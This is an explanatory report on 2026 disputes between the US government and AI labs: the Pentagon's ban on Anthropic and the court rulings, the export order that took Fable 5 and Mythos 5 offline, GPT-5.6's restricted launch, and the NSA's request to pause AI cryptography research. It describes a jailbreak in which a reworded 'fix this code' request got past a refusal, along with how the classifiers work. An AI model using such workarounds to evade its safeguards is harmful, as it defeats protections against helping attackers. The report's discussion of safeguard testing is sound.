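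The two threats also worked badly together as coercion. The threat to exclude Anthropic was more believable if the department could manage without Claude, but the threat to compel it assumed that the department could not. Hegseth's remark about other vendors therefore made exclusion more believable and weakened the case for compulsion. By the end of the week, as Lawfare noted, the administration had apparently dropped compulsion. OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the ban, and by May 1 xAI, Google and six other technology companies had agreed to provide AI for classified systems.

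### After the "final" decision

Michael was negotiating the contract and also wrote the four-page risk assessment behind the designation, although the department's rules assign that task to the under secretary for intelligence. In the memo, dated March 2, he called Anthropic an unacceptable threat to national security. On March 4, the day after Hegseth signed, he emailed Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

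The government's lawyers argued that this email helped their case because officials who wanted to punish Anthropic for its public statements would not have kept negotiating after it made them. Lin drew the opposite conclusion, finding it plausible that officials would have quietly made a deal once they had punished the company in public.

The punishment and the email make sense together as an attempt to force Anthropic to comply. The designation kept up the pressure, and the friendly draft contract gave the company a way out. Using the designation this way would be a legal problem, because Section 3252 lets the secretary exclude a supplier to reduce a risk, not to gain leverage in a negotiation. The designation's usefulness as pressure therefore makes it look less like an honest finding about sabotage.

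It is less clear that signing would have protected Anthropic from punishment. In a later court filing, the government wrote that it feared Anthropic might secretly alter its models whatever the contract allowed. Lin took this as a concession that the company could not have avoided punishment by accepting the terms. In the compliance formula, that would mean a high p_c, the chance of punishment after complying. But lawyers wrote the filing months later, when they had a designation to defend, and Hegseth's ultimatum had clearly implied that a signature would be enough. The filing therefore cannot explain why Anthropic refused in February, though it could well affect how other companies interpret the next ultimatum.

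### What the other offices did

At first the agencies acted together. The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's buying, suspended Claude on its AI platform the same day, and the government's personnel office blocked access to it. The State Department, Treasury, Homeland Security and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission followed within about a week, and part of the Energy Department issued stop-work orders.

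The agreement among agencies was little evidence of how risky Claude was, because they were following Trump's instruction. A State Department message gave "[p]er POTUS" as the reason for cancelling, and GSA announced that it stood with the president.

The unity lasted about four weeks. On March 26 Lin temporarily blocked the ban, and GSA restored Anthropic to its platform. On April 7 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding software flaws, and began offering it to selected organisations for defensive work. Officials from several agencies had already received briefings on it. On April 17 Amodei met senior White House officials to discuss working together, in talks the court record describes as "productive and constructive". Around the same time, news outlets reported that the White House budget office was preparing rules for agencies to use Mythos, and that NASA and the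 NSA had begun deploying it.

NASA's interest did not defy the president, because the injunction had lifted the government-wide ban. The NSA is a harder case because it belongs to the Defense Department, and the injunction did not affect the designation under Section 4713. The six-month phase-out gave the department time to replace the Claude models it already used, but bringing in a new model seems inconsistent with phasing out the supplier.

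Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* reports that the White House was starting to repair relations with Anthropic while the Pentagon was still fighting the company in court. The White House had earlier considered an executive order to remove Anthropic from government systems. Hegseth, meanwhile, told Congress that an "ideological lunatic" ran the company. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar at George Washington University, told Axios that an agency that regulates by contract in effect makes policy for the whole administration. Other agencies then look for exceptions because they do not want to be bound by the Pentagon's failed negotiation.

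For Anthropic, these contacts were evidence that the ban might not last. They also reduced the penalty, because a company loses less from one department's ban if other departments still want its best model. The Pentagon's own threat was no less believable, since the Pentagon kept acting on it.

### What Anthropic stood to lose

The contract ran for two years, so it was worth at most $100 million a year. That was 0.7% of Anthropic's $14 billion run-rate revenue (annual revenue projected from current sales) in February, and about 0.2% of the $47 billion it had reached by May.

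Hegseth's ban on doing business with military contractors threatened far more revenue than the contract was worth. Many large companies sell something to the military, and each would have had to choose between the Pentagon and Anthropic. Anthropic told the court that the measures could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Even $2 billion, the minimum, is twenty times the contract's yearly value and 14% of the February run-rate. Anthropic was suing at the time and had a strong incentive to give a high estimate, but there was some sign of real damage. More than a hundred business customers asked about the measures, and one partner with a multimillion-dollar contract replaced Claude with a rival's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

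The government cited Anthropic's growth in the spring as evidence that the designation had done no harm. Lin gave this little weight, because the injunction had suspended the measures by then. Refusing also brought the company some benefits. On February 28 Claude became the most popular free app in Apple's US store, and OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon reportedly led some users to uninstall ChatGPT.

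Hegseth's order forbidding contractors from dealing with Anthropic was the largest part of the penalty and had the weakest legal basis. The government eventually conceded that no statute allowed the order and stopped defending it.

### Two statutes, two courts

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on March 9. The first, in a federal district court in California, challenged the president's directive, Hegseth's announcement and the designation under Section 3252. The second, filed directly in the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit, concerned Section 4713.

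The California court sided with Anthropic almost from the start. Reason's *Judge Rejects 'Orwellian Notion' That Anthropic Is a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that Lin called the measures "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation" when she granted the March injunction. In her final ruling on August 27, she found that officials had punished the company for its speech and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. She also held that Section 3252 targets covert sabotage, not suppliers that openly insist on contract terms. Hegseth had not explained, as the statute requires, why a milder measure would be inadequate. Lin rejected one claim, that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers, and stressed that the Pentagon could still buy AI from another company.

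The appeals court was more sympathetic to the Pentagon. On April 8 it refused to suspend the other designation while the case went on. It weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against having judges manage the military's AI supply during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On September 25 the court upheld the designation by two votes to one.

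Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might design Claude not to perform certain national security tasks. Under Section 4713, the question was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to the Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The majority had no reason to doubt the company's good intentions. It also rejected the retaliation claim because, according to PJ Media's summary, the exclusion followed from Anthropic's refusal of the contract terms and not from its advocacy of AI safety. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that her colleagues had read the word "manipulate" in the statute too broadly.

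| Measure | What it covered | Position in mid-November 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| President's directive | All use by federal agencies | Blocked as unlawful retaliation |
| Hegseth's order to contractors | Any business with Anthropic | Struck down; government conceded it had no statutory basis |
| Section 3252 designation | Supply for national security systems | Struck down |
| Section 4713 designation | The Pentagon's systems and contractors' work for it | Upheld; Anthropic had asked for a rehearing |

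The two courts also described the technology differently. Lin found that Anthropic could not reach, change or switch off a model once the Pentagon had deployed it, and that its usage policy was only a contractual promise. The appeals court relied on Anthropic's admission that it builds restrictions into Claude. Both descriptions can be true, because a company can train a model to refuse certain tasks before delivery but can do nothing more afterward. The remaining risk concerns the next version, and the judges disagreed about how much that should matter. Lin noted that the department tests every model before using it. At the May hearing, Katsas had said that a model might still be unpredictable, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

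The Pentagon acted against Anthropic under two statutes, so a mistake under one did not undo its action under the other. MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026) reports that, a week after losing in California, the Pentagon told the appeals court that the designations were separate actions. Anthropic had to defeat both to get back into the department's systems, but it defeated only one. This resembles the case in which any of several offices can punish alone, except that here a single office held two independent powers.

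Neither lawsuit had ended by mid-November. Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit on October 13 to reconsider, arguing that the ruling presumptively reaches every government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). In California, the government had appealed the March injunction, but both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. Axios expected an appeal against the August ruling as well (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026). The two sides had announced no settlement.

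### Did the contradictions matter in court?

In California, Lin cited the Defense Production Act threat, Michael's "very close" email and the government's interest in Mythos as inconsistent with any real belief that Anthropic was a saboteur. This inconsistency hurt the government's case a good deal when she weighed its security concerns against the company's right to speak.

Lin used the same kind of evidence to decide whether the official reasons were a pretext. Michael first swore that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation. In his next statement, a week later, he dropped that claim and discussed only the risk in new versions. Lin saw signs of an arbitrary decision in these shifting reasons, the skipped procedures, and the rush to produce a justification after Hegseth had announced the result. She cited the email as additional support and wrote that she would have reached the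 same conclusion without it.

Evidence about what officials believed mattered much less to the statutory question in Washington. If the law depends on what a supplier does, a court can uphold the exclusion even when officials have contradicted themselves about why they wanted it. The majority applied similar reasoning to the steps the Pentagon had skipped. It called the omissions harmless because following those steps would not have changed Hegseth's decision. In its petition, Anthropic complains that the court ignored straightforward evidence of retaliation.

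Mixed signals from officials can therefore weaken a threat by making the company doubt the government's resolve. They can also weaken it in court, but only where the legal power depends on a sincere finding. A colleague's conflicting email is less likely to undermine an agency's case if the agency relies on a broader statute.

### Why the threat failed

Officials carried out their threat, so Anthropic's refusal is poor evidence that the threat was not credible. Under the compliance formula, a simpler explanation is that complying would have harmed Anthropic more than the part of the penalty likely to survive in court. The company said that dropping the two limits would erode its founding purpose. Losing 0.7% of revenue is a small threat by comparison, even if the loss is certain. The ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic was large enough to matter, but the company had a good chance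 of getting a court to block it, and did so in 27 days.

Perhaps no penalty would have worked. Anthropic had publicly committed itself, and a company acting on principle may not weigh how likely it is to be penalized. A single refusal is not enough evidence to tell which of these explanations is right.

Other developers learned that this administration carries out its threats, which should raise their estimate of p_r, the chance of punishment after refusing. They also saw that the punishment came before the deadline and spread to companies that had no part in the dispute. Trade associations told the court that their members feared similar treatment without any findings or process. That fear also raises developers' estimate of p_c, the chance of punishment after complying, so the next threat may work no better.

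The case is a poor guide to safety demands, because the Pentagon was asking a developer to remove limits. A request to pause training would be closer to what Anthropic already says it wants, and the company delayed a training run in November without being ordered to. Rivals took the military's business after Anthropic refused the Pentagon, whereas obeying a pause order that applied only to Anthropic would let them overtake it.

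The Pentagon also had the lawful option, from the beginning, of buying from another company. Switching suppliers wouldn't help an office that wants to stop a dangerous training run.

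## What happened when the US government had AI models withdrawn or held back in June 2026?

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department made Anthropic take its two best models off the market. Two weeks later OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 because White House officials had asked it to. Both cases concerned finished models, and neither interrupted a training run.

### The models and the warning

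Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on June 9. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to selected organisations in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for finding and repairing software flaws. Fable 5 was for the general public, and its safeguards included classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block anything that looks like help with hacking. A jailbreak is a way of getting round such safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) distinguishes narrow jailbreaks, which unlock one behaviour, from universal ones, which unlock a class of harmful behaviour.

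Anthropic and the government were already on poor terms over Mythos. Herrera and Nolan (2026) report in *The week that changed AI* that officials had approved 111 organisations for access, and that Anthropic then told officials it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. Anthropic says it cut off a global telecoms company's access soon after the government asked. The NSA was already pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

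Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, found the jailbreak while testing Fable 5 and reported it to Anthropic. On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else. They suggested telling Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the administration's response to Mythos because of the danger to banks. Jassy spoke to Bessent the same day and also raised a broader concern about the hacking abilities of every lab's models. At least five other companies also called senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*.

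### Friday, June 12

An administration official told Axios that officials talked with Anthropic for hours early on Friday, trying to get it to pull the model. According to an Anthropic source, the government called at 1:00 p.m. Eastern time and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat".

The 90 minutes ended at 2:30 with both models still online. In several calls, Amodei argued that the jailbreak was narrow. During one of them, Bessent told him that this was a bad decision, according to a Politico report cited in Nolan (2026), *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*. On President Trump's instructions, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick phoned Amodei to say that a letter imposing export controls was on its way.

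The letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m., nearly three hours after the deadline. In it, Lutnick required the company to get a licence before exporting either model to any destination or making it available to any foreign national anywhere, and warned of criminal and civil penalties.

Amodei called Lutnick back that evening. According to *The Wall Street Journal*, as quoted in thezvi's *The Once And Future Fable #3*, Amodei said the company could no longer have the model out, and Lutnick replied, "That's the point." A US official gave Axios much the same account for *How the world's top AI models were revived*. Both models were offline by about 10 p.m., less than five hours after the letter arrived.

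Officials and people close to the company disagree about much of that day.

| Point in dispute | Officials | Anthropic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Talks before the order | Hours of talks; the order was a last resort | No word of a national security threat until the 90-minute deadline |
| What officials asked for | Fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model | Take both models down |
| The company's answer | Amodei refused | The company did not refuse to resolve the issue |
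| Evidence | The government's own assessment | Spoken evidence of one narrow jailbreak; no specifics in the letter |
| Approval of the release | Anthropic failed to honour the June executive order | The government had explicitly approved it |

Both accounts of the talks could be true. Officials may have spent the morning urging Anthropic to fix a flaw, then brought up national security and a deadline only at one o'clock.

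Anthropic's claim that it had explicit approval, reported in Axios' *They screwed us*, is harder to accept as it stands. A source close to the company gave Axios a weaker version, in which Anthropic told the government several times about the June 9 release and the government did not object. The lack of an objection was not a promise. Even explicit approval would have had limited value, because no office had the power to approve a release on behalf of the others.

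Jeffrey Kessler, who runs Commerce's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the action "wasn't based on a phone call" and identified CAISI as the part of the department that assesses models (S&P Global, 2026). If officials learned of the jailbreak from Jassy, they had about a day to assess it.

Officials may have had another motive. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reported fears that a Chinese organisation had obtained Mythos. Anthropic told Semafor that the White House had never raised this with it. thezvi cites a later report in The Verge that traced the story to the incident weeks earlier.

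### How a rule about foreigners cut off everyone

Under US export rules, giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States is a "deemed export", which needs a licence just as a shipment abroad would. The directive therefore covered a French engineer in California as well as a customer in Paris. Because the directive took effect immediately and Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, the company blocked all users.

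Lutnick's letter was an "is-informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs an export licence. The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary licence applications. Kessler testified that Commerce does not need their formal sign-off for such a letter, and that this one had no interagency review. That explains how Commerce could act within a day of Jassy's call.

The legal basis for Commerce's action was doubtful. Four House members, two from each party, questioned it in a June 18 letter to Lutnick, Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They identified the rule that Commerce appeared to be using, which concerns exports for military intelligence purposes, and asked what evidence there was of such a use. They also asked whether Commerce had skipped the interagency and public-notice steps legally required before it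 controls an emerging technology. Charlie Bullock, a legal researcher, told Herrera and Nolan that Commerce's letter was "on very shaky legal ground" because Congress had not designed these powers for a model that people only query over the internet. The model itself stays on Anthropic's servers, and users receive only its answers. thezvi thought Anthropic would probably win on that point if a judge heard it, but that suing would mostly end the chance of a political settlement.

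Anthropic negotiated instead of going to court, and had both models back in 19 days. In its earlier dispute with the Pentagon, the company had waited 27 days for a court to block the ban.

The shutdown also hurt the agency that had pushed for it. Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* reports that some NSA analysts lost access to the model, although they may have kept earlier versions. The agency's red teams, which attack government networks to find weaknesses, reportedly had access only through Project Glasswing. No export rule stops an American agency from using an American model, so the NSA's loss of access was probably an accident. An interagency review might have caught it, because the NSA's parent, the Defense Department, could have asked about the agency's access.

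### The way back to July 1

Senior Anthropic engineers were in Washington by Sunday, June 14, but by Tuesday the talks had stalled. According to press accounts, officials wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many security experts believe no developer can build. Officials told Anthropic that they would lift the restrictions once it had met their security concerns, according to people who spoke to Bloomberg, whose report Fortune (2026) carried. The assurance included no test for deciding when Anthropic had done enough.

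Anthropic's eventual fix was a new classifier trained to recognise the technique in Amazon's report, a much narrower goal than making the model unbreakable. A US official told Axios that the company made further changes after CAISI and the NSA found its initial ones inadequate. The National Cyber Director, the White House science office and the Treasury also joined the technical talks, and the heads of various agencies gradually approved the result. Anthropic reports that the classifier blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding.

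On June 26 Lutnick allowed access to Mythos 5 for more than 100 American companies and agencies, including their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's own foreign employees. He kept the right to change the list and the terms, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable 5 was still restricted the next day, when Axios' *Scoop* (2026) on its expected return reported that other agencies were satisfied but the Pentagon and the NSA still had to agree. Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 became available again on July 1.

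Commerce had imposed the controls without asking the other departments, but several agencies had to be satisfied before it removed them. If each agency independently had a 0.8 probability of accepting a given fix, the probability that all of them accepted it would be 0.51 (0.8³) with three agencies and 0.33 with five. A company can improve the fix and try again, as Anthropic did, but each attempt keeps its product off the market longer.

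The fix may not have made anyone much safer. Anthropic found that several less capable models could identify the same software flaws that Fable 5 had found for Amazon's researchers. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same, including its small Haiku 4.5. Anthropic also says CAISI's researchers consider both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. That is somewhat at odds with the official's account that CAISI rejected the first changes, though safeguards can be strong in general and still miss one technique.

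The government got more from Anthropic's promises about future models. The company agreed to give officials earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, lend its staff to government testers, set aside computing power for their research, and report serious jailbreaks quickly. According to 9to5Mac, Lutnick's letter lifting the controls also cited a commitment to report malicious activity.

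### GPT-5.6

OpenAI was already discussing GPT-5.6 with the administration when Anthropic's models went offline. Two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, then asked it to release the model first to a small group of approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* calls this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. A source said the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability.

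The limited preview began on June 26 with about 20 organisations, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington, CAISI ran more tests, and the general release followed on July 9.

| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Channel | Calls from several officials, then a letter from the Commerce secretary | Request from two White House offices |
| Timing | Three days after release | Before release |
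| Notice | 90 minutes, by the company's account | Talks had begun before June 12 |
| Legal basis | Export rules, which lawyers disputed | None; OpenAI agreed |
| Immediate effect | Every user lost access | About 20 organisations had access |
| Full release | July 1, after 19 days | July 9, after 13 days |

Accounts of this arrangement differ. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer", according to The Information. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says more mildly that the company had told the government which partners were taking part. A source told Axios that Lutnick wanted to be sure every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model.

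When the wider release came, though, a White House official denied that anyone had cleared it. "No such permission is required or granted," the official told Axios for its July 8 report (*Scoop*, 2026), adding that release decisions rest entirely with the companies. This was legally correct and consistent with the June executive order. But later in July Kessler told the House committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the order's voluntary process. A developer would therefore think it was free to refuse or expect to be punished for refusing, depending on which official it had heard.

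### How good were the demands?

By the officials' account, the 1:00 p.m. demand let Anthropic either fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, but they had not explained what would count as fixed. Anthropic could switch off a model within the 90-minute deadline, but it could hardly have trained and tested a classifier in that time, so its real choice was between withdrawing the model and refusing. Lutnick's letter was much clearer about what the company had to stop doing, and the company stopped within hours, but the letter was no clearer about how to resume.

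The threat behind the call was also oddly weak, even though officials carried it out, because the punishment for refusing to withdraw the models was an order to withdraw them. In the compliance formula, this makes the penalty F about as large as C, the cost of complying. Since p_r − p_c can't be more than 1, (p_r − p_c) × F can't be much more than C. A company that thinks the demand is mistaken therefore has little to lose by waiting for the order, which is roughly what Anthropic did.

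A company that withdraws a model voluntarily can restore it when it likes, but because Anthropic waited for an order, it needed Lutnick's permission. Its refusal also annoyed the officials who would soon judge its fix. One source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access. Even thezvi, who regarded the government's technical case as nonsense, thought Anthropic should have taken Fable 5 down and argued afterwards.

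OpenAI faced a less burdensome demand and a more visible threat, so complying was the obvious choice. It expected the preview to last a couple of weeks. When Altman told staff about the plan, Anthropic's models had been offline for 12 days, with no date for their return. Fear of an order may not fully explain OpenAI's decision, because the company was already cooperating before June 12. It also called the limited preview the "strongest path to broader availability", which proved a reasonable forecast.

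Both companies got what officials had led them to expect, which should make the next assurance a little more believable. But Anthropic's experience before the order is a reason for doubt. It had worked with the government on testing Fable 5 for weeks before the launch, and that did not protect it from the order. The settlement did not fully protect it afterwards either, at least on paper, because Lutnick's June 26 letter allowed Commerce to tighten the terms again if circumstances changed.

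### Objections and replies

Katie Moussouris, a security expert whom Anthropic asked to read Amazon's report, said there had been no real jailbreak. By her account, the researchers gave the models code with known or deliberately planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but agreed to "fix this code", and the researchers then turned its repairs into test scripts by hand, the kind of work defenders do every day. Nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter asking the administration to reverse the controls, and its organiser, Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, told Axios that the government had in effect barred American models from defensive research (*Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*).

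A defender of the order could answer that even if the results were harmless, a simple rewording got past one safeguard, so a more skilled attacker may get past the rest. thezvi takes this argument seriously and proposes a test to settle it. Testers would choose real, unpatched software with a flaw that Mythos can find and exploit but weaker models can't, then check whether the rewording lets Fable 5 do so too. If it does, the officials were right to worry. This test is much better than Amazon's, which used flaws that many weaker models could also find.

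The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic meeting with White House to resolve Mythos and Fable AI restrictions* quotes David Sacks, a White House adviser, blaming Anthropic for having "prioritized the continued offering of the consumer model over safety". Sacks also denied any connection with the Pentagon dispute. An official answered the complaint that the government had singled out one company by saying that no other model on the market had reached the level of Mythos. The treatment of GPT-5.6 two weeks later partly supports that reply, since officials did intervene when a rival reached a similar level, though far more gently.

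The members of Congress who objected were more concerned with procedure. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House committee, complained that the government was now issuing major policy in private letters to single companies. Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the bureau's policies before paying for more enforcement. Kessler answered that more regulation did not mean more national security. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set out in law.

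Nolan reports that Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress warned the directive could make labs less open with the government. Anthropic's promises in the settlement suggest the opposite for now, but they are weak evidence of what developers would disclose if they had a choice. The company had just filed to sell shares to the public and needed to avoid having its best product switched off again.

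### What companies and allies concluded

Business customers saw a new risk. According to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown*, the research firm Gartner noted that no government had previously blocked a model customers were already using, and warned that it would probably happen again. Stamos said companies were signing backup contracts with non-American suppliers and setting up open-weight models, which users can run on their own machines and no supplier can switch off.

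Allied governments had less warning than Anthropic did. Keir Starmer, the British prime minister, asked for an exemption for British users, and the administration refused. A US official told the *New York Post*, in remarks quoted by thezvi, that the idea of exempting another country was "completely illogical". The refusal meant that the order also shut out Britain's AI Security Institute, which had helped to test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch.

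Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, said it was never a good idea to have only one option. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and said that others can unplug infrastructure they control. Earlier in June, the European Union had begun its own programme to reduce dependence on foreign technology, so the shutdown strengthened an existing policy. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment told Axios that Chinese models would be an attractive backup for some uses, but that no country was close enough to the United States in chips or data centres to make the administration reconsider.

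## Do researchers stop when a government asks them to?

In June 2026, anyone with an account could check whether Anthropic had obeyed the Commerce Department. Research is harder to stop, because most of it leaves no trace outside the laboratory and a mathematician who has agreed to drop a problem may keep thinking about it. American officials have still asked researchers several times to pause their work, most recently in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps data secret as it crosses the internet.

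### The NSA's request to OpenAI and Anthropic

heise online's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research* reports that the NSA wanted the two companies to pause this research, and to do such work only through tightly defined teams that coordinated closely with it. A company could satisfy that request by ending the work altogether or, arguably, by moving it into a small group and keeping the agency informed.

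The request came before rumours about broken encryption spread online in late November. Heise online, citing the Financial Times, reports that the NSA was reacting to a discovery that the companies have not published. Ollie Whitehouse, technical director of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, but said there was no immediate danger.

The NSA had no known legal power to insist, and it could hardly threaten to stop buying because it needed at least one of the companies. In May, The Decoder's *Anthropic may keep supplying Claude to the NSA* relayed a New York Times report that intelligence agencies did not have enough of Nvidia's newest chips to run current models from OpenAI and others. Anthropic's Mythos ran on older chips, which supposedly made it the only short-term solution for the NSA's classified networks. The White House chief of staff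 personally approved the arrangement, despite the Pentagon's ban. The White House also approved $9 billion for new chips, subject to congressional approval, so the NSA may not depend on Anthropic for long.

### Two statements on one day

On December 2 the NSA wrote in a notice that the AI companies' discoveries, "alongside the existing concerns about quantum computing", present a "significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information, according to Arab News' *Tech companies call for encryption systems upgrade as cybersecurity fears mount*. Quantum computers, which are still under development, could solve some of the problems behind today's encryption far faster than ordinary computers. But in a joint statement the same day, the NSA, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps protect civilian networks, wrote that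 recent AI advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat", according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*.

Both statements can be true. The first counts AI and quantum computing together, and the second covers AI alone. The second also rules out only a threat that is both immediate and widespread, so it is consistent with a serious threat that comes later or an immediate one that is narrow.

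The NSA also wrote for different readers. MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* says the agency wrote its own notice for the owners, operators and vendors of systems that handle intelligence, military command and weapons. Some of their secrets have to last for decades, and the NSA warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later. Suppose an adversary records a diplomatic cable in 2026 that must stay secret for 25 years. If someone breaks its encryption in 2036, the adversary can read it 15 years too early, whereas a card payment recorded on the same day would be worthless by then.

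OpenAI and Anthropic probably learned little about the danger from the wording, since they had found the weaknesses themselves. They needed to know how much the government wanted the research to stop, and the two statements did little to clarify that. Publicly, the three offices asked for faster upgrades to post-quantum cryptography, which is encryption designed to withstand both ordinary and quantum computers. The NSA is the only agency named in published accounts as privately asking for a pause. An executive who compared the messages could reasonably conclude that the whole government wanted the upgrades and that one agency wanted the pause.

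### What the companies restricted

That evening, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed a statement supporting the government's guidance on the upgrades, along with Amazon, Apple, Cloudflare, Microsoft and Oracle. On December 5, OpenAI and Anthropic issued their own statement, which is the closest thing to an answer on research, but it does not mention the NSA's request.

In that statement, which OpenAI published on its website, the two companies said they had restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. They said they were withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries, and strengthening safeguards so that their models, including those they use internally, would not help anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. They had also moved the upgrade of their own systems forward by several years, to the first half of 2027.

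They did not agree to stop testing what their models can do to encryption. They argued that they need to know this before releasing a model, and that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act. AFP asked the NSA for comment and got no immediate reply.

OpenAI had reportedly already moved partway towards the small teams that the NSA wanted. *OpenAI Restricts AI Research Into Breaking Encryption*, a Free Press Journal article citing The Information, reports that chief research officer Mark Chen told researchers to stop using the company's models on mathematical problems that could break encryption, because a breakthrough might "melt the internet". It adds that OpenAI continued the work on a "need to know" basis. OpenAI has not confirmed the message, and nothing published connects it to the NSA. Chen may have had the same worry independently. If the account is right, most of OpenAI's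 researchers stopped this work and a few continued.

On November 30, Anthropic released theoretical papers on lattice cryptography, the branch of mathematics behind two of the new post-quantum standards. thezvi, in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, quotes the company as saying that it had first shown drafts to outside cryptographers and the US government, and that the results had no practical consequences for today's security systems. The December 5 statement describes the undisclosed weaknesses as unrelated to these papers. Anthropic therefore seems to have published the harmless results and held back the others.

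The companies' main argument against a pause, which they credited to the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, was that it would not hold back adversaries. Their own experience supports this. OpenAI and Anthropic found weaknesses separately, so a third laboratory could presumably do the same, and a pause at two American companies would not slow that laboratory.

This is a weaker answer to the fear of theft, which VandeHei's reporting suggests was on some officials' minds. A thief doesn't need to be able to make the discovery. Each new result on a company's servers is one more thing to steal, and a pause would limit the number. Restricting access and tightening security address theft more directly, without giving up the early warning, but they depend on the companies' security being good, which an outsider cannot judge from a press statement.

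The partial answer also makes practical sense for a company. Confining the research to a few people is a small burden and protects the company from a disastrous leak. If the company ended the research, it would not know what its next model could do, while its rival might continue.

### Academic cryptographers, 1977 to 1981

The NSA had tried to restrain cryptography research once before, when the researchers were university mathematicians and engineers. Until the mid-1970s, governments had done most of the serious work in the field, in secret. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford published the idea of public-key cryptography, which lets two people communicate secretly without first sharing a key. The following year, Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) devised a practical version, RSA.

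In July 1977, Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional society that published much of the new research on cryptography. He warned that publishing such papers, or presenting them to foreigners at a conference, might break arms export rules. Meyer wrote as an ordinary member of the society and did not mention that he worked for the NSA. Journalists soon found out, and the agency said he had acted on his own.

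The threat was ambiguous. Meyer named a real law with criminal penalties, but the State Department, which administered it, had not complained. The IEEE passed the warning on and left the decision to the researchers and their employers. MIT held up the mailing of the RSA paper for a few months while its lawyers considered the risk. Stanford's lawyer thought publication was legal but worried about what a prosecution would do to two students who were due to speak at a conference that October. Hellman presented their papers while the students stood beside him.

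Nobody abandoned the research. In May 1978 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which interprets the law for the executive branch, told the president's science adviser that it was unconstitutional to use the export rules to restrain private scientists from publishing their cryptographic ideas. The opinion did not become public until 1980, so for two years researchers still had reason to fear restrictions that the government's own lawyers had rejected.

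The NSA had a stronger tool in the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, which lets the Patent Office forbid an inventor to disclose an invention when a defense agency judges that disclosure would harm national security. Violating such an order can be punished by up to two years in prison. In spring 1978 the office imposed orders on George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee who had designed an encryption device, and on Carl Nicolai and his fellow inventors in Seattle, who had built a voice scrambler.

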